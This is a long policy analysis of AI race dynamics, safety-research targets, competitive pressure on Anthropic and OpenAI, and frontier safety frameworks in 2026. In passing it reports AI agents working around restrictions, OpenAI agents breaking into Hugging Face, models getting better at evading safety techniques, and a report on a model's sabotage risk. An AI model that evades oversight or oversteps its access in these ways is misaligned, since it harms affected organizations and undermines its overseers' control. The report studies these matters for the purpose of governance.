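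A cap on AI R&D compute takes effect immediately, while a rule that makes companies wait before using new models in their own research works more gradually. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by only 37 days. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as such waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its longer-term benefits.

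Dean and Larsen think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover or to deal with the other problems of recursive self-improvement. They would use the year to arrange something more lasting, such as an international agreement to slow down. Their colleague Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

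Their disagreement with Amodei, who has higher hopes for an extra year or two, is partly about what counts as enough. If a year lowered the risk from 75% to 40%, as Gan judged when building his model, Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction, and Lifland could still find the remaining 40% intolerable.

### Why nobody has agreed on a sufficient level

The main obstacle is that nobody knows how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), shows how much depends on this. It examines whether a regulator could keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1% and also keep every advance in capability within 12 months of its original date.

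Without any safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Meeting the limit means halving the danger 5.8 times. If the company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months (the original 18 plus the permitted 12), which seems to leave time to spare. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the company would miss the limit even if it did nothing else for 30 months.

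A company that wants to meet both limits can do only safety research at first and start its original model development schedule later. Compute quadruples in a year in this scenario, so a company that starts development a year late can carry out the original research program with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. At the lowest productivity of safety research for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. The regulator would have to choose the plan before knowing whether safety research was productive enough.

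More money doesn't necessarily answer a safety question sooner, because some of the work can't be divided among people. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work from one researcher, which a team could share, and then three months of watching agents in ordinary use. It would take one person 15 months, four people six months, 12 people four months, and a hundred people just over three months. A safety budget can be too small, but beyond some size, most of the remaining time is observation that more staff can't shorten.

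AI could shorten the part of safety work that can be divided among a team. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. The researchers could score each attempt at this problem, so the result is weaker evidence of how much AI would help with problems where nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like.

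### Setting a target anyway

Companies and governments can set targets for safety work without knowing how much is enough. The simplest target is a share of resources. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more than five times the share of R&D compute that Anthropic reported. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) collects several options for American regulation. One option, in the example figures Gan quotes, would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for work that advances capability.

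An auditor can check whether a company uses a fixed share of its compute for safety work, and the company can plan around that share. But the company meets the target even if the research fails. In Gan's comparison, fixed shares determine when each advance in capability arrives but leave the level of risk uncertain, while a limit on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain.

Targets set by time have the same weakness, because sixty days, nine months or two years can pass without researchers solving anything. These targets are attractive because everyone can see when the period ends. But even a rule about waiting needs a verified account of the company's compute, as Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026).

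A target based on demonstrated safety comes closest to what people want, but it is the hardest to define. Another of the AI Futures Project's options is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for 18 months would run a total risk of about 17%, and four companies doing so independently would run a combined risk of about 52%. Assessors also have no way to tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1% or 5%, since an existential catastrophe has never happened.

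Developers could more easily test for particular failures that have already happened, such as an agent working around a restriction. To be 95% confident that this happens less than once in 10,000 hours of work, they would need about 30,000 hours of realistic testing without a case. A large company could do that in days by running agents in parallel. The work would still have to be realistic enough that the agents behaved as they would outside a test, and a clean result would apply only to the failure they were testing for.

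IFP suggests a conditional version, in which experts would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff from that research to safety, to society's defenses or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP argues that concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Someone who expects progress to stay gradual gives up little by agreeing to a threshold they expect no company to reach.

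## What competition does to a developer's safety choices

A developer that sets a safety target still has to stick to it while its rivals keep advancing. Researchers have modeled this pressure since at least 2013, and the events of 2026 provide an imperfect test of their models.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

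score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

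Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time, there is no disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff because a win is worth 1. The cut also creates a 0.01 chance of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.005 overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

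As both teams cut safety, winning becomes less valuable because it ends in disaster more often. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, equals the loss. Each team still wins half the time, as before, but half of all races now end in disaster and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. A team that returned to complete safety on its own would do worse, since it would win only one race in eight.

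For any number of teams, n, the safety level they settle on is:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams instead of two, each team's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning as much as before, but the team now wins only a fifth of the time, so it runs the added risk less often. Lower enmity makes the race safer. If enmity (e) is 0.5, overtaking the rival is worth half as much, and two teams take every precaution. Giving skill more weight (a higher µ) also makes the race safer, because skill then decides more races and a team gains less by cutting safety.

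### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
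| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it is at least 1 ahead, it takes every precaution.

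There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. More teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the winner among five is rarely weak.

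The effect of information is an argument against having developers publish their loss curves and compute figures, since each company would learn how close its rivals are. But the main purpose of those disclosures is to make an agreement possible, and the teams in this model have no way to make one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. In a 2026 model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Publishing is therefore most dangerous when companies learn how close the race is and have no prospect of agreeing to slow it.

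The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out is a simplification. Real companies see some of what their rivals do and adjust, although they often learn about a rival's best model months after it exists. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states another assumption behind a race to the bottom, which is that money spent on responsible development adds less speed than other spending. Even if safety work adds some speed, as long as it adds less, companies could in principle keep cutting safety work until winning was barely worth the danger.

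### Racing towards an outcome nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

They also find a critical number of firms, above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 10 if its AI works, a catastrophe costs every firm 40, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. Even for a firm certain to win, building the AI has a negative expected value:

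(0.75 × 10) − (0.25 × 40) = −2.5

If three equal firms race, each has a one-third chance at the gain but bears the full risk of catastrophe, for an expected value of −7.5. A firm that drops out gives up its chance at the gain and still bears the risk from the other two. If that risk is as high as it was with three firms, its expected value falls to −10, so it does better by racing, even though all three would be at zero if none raced. Dropping out would make sense only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe below about 19%.

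Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita added that companies may support regulation because a common rule would relieve this pressure. This could explain, without assuming bad faith, why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, but it doesn't rule out self-interest.

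Limits on computing power could backfire in this model. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the effect of competition using the takeoff model from his work on dividing compute. In the model, three racing companies each put half their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the capability share at the level best for the three together, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

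The gap comes from how much safety each company demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures safety as a reduction in cumulative hazard, where a hazard of 0.69 corresponds to an even chance of catastrophe. Companies acting together would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A company acting alone counts only its own third of the harm, so it demands three times as much, or 0.0075. At the pace of the race, another month would reduce the hazard by 0.083, and the companies still refuse it. The fear of losing the prize to a rival has to account for the rest, about nine-tenths of the 0.083.

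Gan assumed that racing companies would use half their compute for research, then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so. That strength is therefore not a measurement of how competitive the industry is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition would make companies use half their compute for research. The model is better evidence about which rules would help. In the model, requiring every company to put 25% of its compute into safety, while leaving each free to choose its speed, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%.

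The two models differ in emphasis on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower itself. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and he warns that they might not slow down at all if the prizes were different. In both models, rivals have to believe the commitment, and embedded evaluators could help convince them.

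### When competition leaves safety intact

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the 2013 model a disaster hurts every team equally. The result changes a great deal if an accident destroys only the careless team's project and the other team can then finish its own. In the example with two teams, a cut in safety now risks handing the prize to the rival. A short calculation shows where they settle:

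s² = ½ + ½ × (1 − s)

The left side is the value of finishing ahead instead of behind. The right side is the loss from being less safe, which now matters both when a team finishes first and when it finishes second and the leader has failed. The resulting safety level is about 0.78, compared with 0.5 before. The first AI fails 22% of the time instead of 50%, and both fail 5% of the time.

Experiments suggest that this kind of penalty restrains leaders more than laggards. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company moves one step in each round if it develops safely and one and a half if it doesn't, but every unsafe round raises the chance that it will lose all its winnings at the end. Over the expected nine rounds, always developing unsafely would put a company four and a half steps ahead of a rival that always developed safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in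 an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a similar game, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A player who is behind has less to lose from an accident, and the weak teams in the 2013 model likewise take the most risk. People in an experiment don't answer to investors or fear for their lives, so the size of the effect may be quite different for companies.

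Customers can also make safety profitable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt other people. Buyers will pay less for a product they expect to harm them, so competition doesn't necessarily make companies less careful about their customers' safety. But companies pay for much of their safety research before the first sale, and in a crowded market each company has fewer sales to recover that cost. A $1 billion safety project costs $20 per customer if two companies share a market of 100 million people equally, and $100 if ten do. Reputation also protects customers less when there are many sellers or their products are similar.

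A company has less reason to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this incentive is weakest when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first but seldom race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, the threat of huge lawsuits, and doctors and patients who strongly prefer medicines with a proven record. All of these safeguards are much weaker in AI, which suggests that the damage comes from competition combined with weak safeguards, not from competition alone.

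Companies sometimes have a reason to wait, too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may hold back and let its rivals discover the problems unless being first brings a large advantage. When it does, firms deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar. An essay in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, argues that the advantage of being first is weak, because competitors quickly copy AI advances and few AI products become more valuable as more people use them. That may be true of chatbots, but it is less convincing for a company that expects its AI to do most of the work of building the next one, since an early lead could then grow.

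The danger can itself change the race, if the people in charge believe in it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers two sides that can each build superintelligence or pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does. But a side that expects its rival to pause will prefer to pause as well if:

chance of doom > W ÷ (W + D)

Here W is the benefit of winning and D is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If the probability of doom is above the threshold, an agreement to pause can hold without punishment as long as each side can check on the other. But as in Carlsmith's example of two countries, each side prefers to build if it expects the other to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei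 puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. By this reasoning, Anthropic should be willing to pause if it could be sure its rivals would, while someone who shares Jensen Huang's estimate of zero would not be willing to pause even then.

Gan identifies another way out of the race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

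### The pressure on companies in 2026

These models assume a prize large enough to change what companies do. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), and developers will need to outpace their competitors to profit from it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's own computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate and make sense only if the company grows enormously.

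Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its share sale, describes this exposure to investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) explains that some of the company's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage quickly. Missing some payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements. A company in that position has good reason to fear falling behind its rivals, even temporarily.

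In the same filing, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the safety measures to match. It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These passages show that Anthropic's management considers the conflict between speed and safety real enough to disclose, though they don't show that the company has neglected safety.

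According to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down on its own, and that it says its business will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this will find it hard to give up research on recursive self-improvement, the kind that worries people most.

Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April, released Fable 5 to the public in June, and had updated versions of Fable and Mythos ready by the start of September. A six-week safety check would take up about half the average time between these releases. Anthropic didn't necessarily test less, since it could have started earlier, put more people and agents on the work, or changed less from one version to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less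 cautious competitor. This is a reason to expect shorter tests, but it doesn't show that any particular company has shortened them.

The evidence that customers influence safeguards is firmer. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the September versions of Fable and Mythos addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals. Anthropic said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might interrupt legitimate work.

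Whether Anthropic became less safe depends on which interventions it removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its safeguards used to stop 1,000 biology questions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and now stop 150. The 85% figure is the same whether those 150 include all 10 dangerous questions or only five. In the first case, the company has improved its product and lost no protection, but in the second, half the dangerous questions get through. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, so two close rivals under similar pressure evidently don't always loosen their safeguards together.

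People who have worked at the companies describe the pressure more directly. Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that staff at AI companies constantly ask themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Both men are critics, and people who are content with their employer's choices are less likely to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic has made the same point in its own defense. After the White House accord in September, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the remark from a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin.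 Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled that episode better.

The evidence shows that companies watch their rank closely, that they adjust safeguards when customers object, and that some staff feel that rivals' progress puts pressure on safety decisions, but it doesn't show that any company would have tested a given model for longer without competitors. A monopoly might also have hurried, to repay its investors or because its leaders thought the benefits were urgent. To separate these causes, an outside investigator would need a company's internal schedules and its recorded reasons for changing them. A test cut short in the week after a rival announced a launch would be much stronger evidence of competitive pressure than a short test alone.

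### What it cost companies to hold back

The clearest case of restraint is Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the first time the company had publicly judged a model too dangerous for general release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, wrote that Anthropic was then valued at around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to sell shares, and thought the unusual decision could pay off in the long run.

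Anthropic later widened access to 150 organizations. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reported that by then the early users had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, and Mozilla had fixed 271 that the model identified in its Firefox browser. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network without human help. Defenders had about two months to use these abilities before Fable 5 reached the public.

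Amodei counts the delay among the safety measures that cost Anthropic a great deal commercially, along with strict filters on biology questions, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much the delay cost, because Anthropic hasn't said how much it would have earned by selling Mythos to everyone in April. It probably lost two months of sales to customers who would have paid for the stronger model, but it gained publicity and the goodwill of the organizations it helped. By September it was reportedly hoping for a valuation of around $2 trillion, so the delay clearly didn't ruin the company, though the valuation might have been even higher without the delay.

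The Mythos delay is weaker evidence against the race models than it seems. According to Leodex, Anthropic expected rivals to release models of the same class within six to 12 months, so a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. In the version of the 2013 model where every team's capability is public, a leader also takes more precautions when its lead is large. A company that held back for two months when a rival was three weeks behind would be a harder test of the models.

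OpenAI's restraint in 2026 came mostly after something had gone wrong. It halted some of its training twice, in August and September, and canceled a release. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), these decisions and failed training runs together delayed it by weeks to months. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. These consequences fall on the company that had the accident, like the penalty that makes teams more careful in the revised two-team example. A cautious company might therefore not be slower overall. For example, an extra month of checks that prevents a six-week pause saves the company about two weeks.

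OpenAI doesn't appear to have lost its place because of the pauses, at least at first. Mowshowitz writes that it was Anthropic that struggled in the third quarter, when its revenue grew "only" 45% in three months, and he attributes this mainly to the relative quality of its models. This is weak evidence about the effect of the pauses, since a training pause in August would mostly affect models released later.

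Companies will face harder choices once they have public shareholders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving any launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills, the promises to customers and the effect on executives' pay. Anthropic has enough cash for such a delay. Losing a tenth of the third quarter's revenue would cost it about $1.7 billion, and Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand. The greater danger is that customers leave during the delay and don't come back, or that investors sell because they think Anthropic has lost its lead.

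Sharma also proposes that boards decide in advance who can stop a launch, what evidence is enough to restart it, and what happens to a manager who goes ahead anyway. Anthropic's charter gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company's success, the right to elect most of the board. But outside shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year. Most investors who wanted Anthropic to be more careful would therefore have to rely on someone else to enforce those terms.

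### Whether a country that slows down loses its lead

Trump's main stated reason for refusing is that American companies could still lose to China if they agreed to slow down. Avi Parrack examined this objection in October 2026 for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks whether the United States can slow down without losing to China. Parrack concludes that it can, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. This is a more important advantage than its research lead, which is only a few months.

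Extra compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could match its counterpart's research compute with 29% of its own, or use twice as much for research and still have over 40% left for safety, security and customers.

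This gives a rough limit on how far American companies could slow down alone. The 15% cap on capability work that Dean and Larsen propose would cut a company's research compute by a factor of about 4.4. If its Chinese counterpart had no cap and had been using the same share of its compute for research, the American company would have 80% as much research compute as the Chinese one. By the same square-root relationship, it would do research about 11% more slowly and lose a little over a month of its lead each year. That loss would be small over a year or two, but the United States could not sustain it indefinitely.

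Compute also determines how much AI a country can use once it has built it. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or in defense. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over for everything else:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

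Parrack adds that slowing down would give American companies time to protect their work from spies. A lead of a few months is worth little if China can steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it. Racing ahead with poor security might even help China by giving it a better model to steal.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single national project while American companies stayed divided. By Parrack's ratio, an American company with a quarter of the country's compute would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China, and its research might be 1.5 times as fast. A company with a ninth would have the same amount as China. The objection matters most if American compute is spread over many developers. The United States could respond by letting companies share some of their work, but that would need the kind of antitrust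 waiver that Sacks opposes.

Export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China, might also fail during a slowdown. If the American compute advantage fell from 9:1 to 4:1, a company with a quarter of American compute would have no advantage over a project that pooled all of China's. A slowdown that depends on compute therefore requires that the controls hold, or at least that the United States notice early if they are failing. New data centers take time to build, which would give some warning.

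The United States could also lose its lead by misjudging how fast China was moving. Suppose it is four months ahead and its companies cut their research speed by half. If they had been 1.9 times as fast as their Chinese rivals, they would now move at 95% of the rivals' speed and lose about half a month of the lead in a year. If they had been only 1.3 times as fast, they would move at 65% of the rivals' speed and lose the whole lead in less than a year. Parrack's case depends heavily on the 1.9, which is an estimate. A government could start with a mild slowdown, measure how the gap changed and adjust, provided its companies could speed up again quickly.

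The gap is hard to measure because it depends on what people compare. Parrack's estimate of a few months is for research. Anthropic's estimate of six to 12 months before rivals matched Mythos is for public releases, and it includes American rivals. Companies also keep their best models private for a while, so the gap between unreleased models may be larger or smaller than the gap between released ones. If progress doubles in speed, a Chinese developer that stays six months behind will be twice as far behind in capability.

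Once people have copied a model whose weights anyone can download, nobody can withdraw it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is one such model, and it is still good at hacking. If the leading American developers slowed down, defenders would have more time before the most dangerous abilities first appeared, but they might have less time between when those abilities appeared in a closely guarded model and when they reached one that anyone can run.

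## What company frameworks and agreements require when rivals press ahead

A developer's safety rules matter most when following them would mean falling behind competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published such rules, and all three let themselves relax them if a competitor is less careful. Recent laws and agreements add outside checks, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

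### From a threshold to a decision

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer defines a dangerous level of capability, tests whether a model has reached it, adds the required safeguards and decides whether to continue. OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets High and Critical thresholds for its models. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even for a model it doesn't plan to release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

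On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It then extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, the first model it had confirmed at that level. Astra was on the market by September 11.

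A developer can only test a model after building it, so the model may cross a threshold before the safeguards for that level exist. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face before the company reached any conclusion about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as background to OpenAI's August pause. An accident therefore helped prompt a pause that the threshold was supposed to trigger.

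Test results can also be unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It said the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like, and published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. When results are unclear, a company that is behind a rival has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

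### If safeguards aren't ready and a rival is ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever anyone else does. The recommendations for more capable AI are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

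An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic promises to delay. The promises cover only "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors are close and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

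Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic needs two more months to secure a highly capable model, and two rivals have similar models. Anthropic has to take the two months only if both rivals are careful. It also doesn't have to wait if a rival keeps its safety work secret, because its promise depends on having strong evidence of that care.

Anthropic can still wait in such a case, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. It must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to use a competitor as an excuse, but the company's governing bodies still make the final decision.

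Anthropic also has a lot of discretion over which models count as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. In the policy's hypothetical example of doubling, better algorithms and more compute normally multiply effective training compute by nine in a year. At double the speed, one year would bring two years' growth, multiplying it by 81.

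METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier seems close to this threshold. But the policy's threshold is for progress in overall capability, measured against the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much to the research. It would also matter how much of the acceleration AI caused, which METR and Tadepalli dispute.

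OpenAI's exception is narrower, and a rival's lead alone is not enough to trigger it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

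The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document about its legal duties, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place, and OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework to Astra in September 2026. OpenAI has also said it is working on a framework for its newer training safeguards, and that framework could change the clause.

Google DeepMind's exception is the vaguest. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level goes on general release only after a company body accepts the case that it is safe. But Google describes some of its measures as recommendations for the industry, since they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

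The table shows what each company has promised if it has a dangerous model and its safeguards aren't ready:

| Situation | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Waits, if the model is highly capable | Waits | Waits |
| Close rivals all have strong safeguards | Waits until it matches them, if the model is highly capable | Waits | Waits |
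| A rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May go ahead | May lower its requirements but has to stay safer than the rival | May not apply all of its measures |

The reasoning behind these exceptions is that one company's caution achieves little if a dangerous model is already available. This is sometimes true, but it becomes less convincing when several companies rely on it. Suppose a careless developer's model leads to 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and the models of four careful companies lead to two each, for a total of 108. If one of the four relaxes its safeguards and its model leads to 10 attacks, the total rises by about 7%, which the company might call insignificant. If all four do, the total rises to 140, an increase of about 30%.

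None of the three frameworks requires a set share of resources for safety work. Anthropic's original policy did require using 1% of compute to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, but Anthropic replaced this with more general language in October 2024. Its policy now makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the work gets "sufficient resources", but does not define "sufficient".

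### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This requirement applied regardless of what competitors did, until version 3.0 of the policy removed it on February 24, 2026.

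Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost.

This is a serious argument, and Scott Alexander makes a similar one against stopping alone. But Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise before anyone had tested whether keeping it would do the harm Anthropic feared. The race models also suggest that a company can slow its rivals by committing to go slower itself, as long as they believe it, so Anthropic lost some of that influence when it dropped the promise.

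Its defenders reply that the promise was never as firm as people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the EA Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

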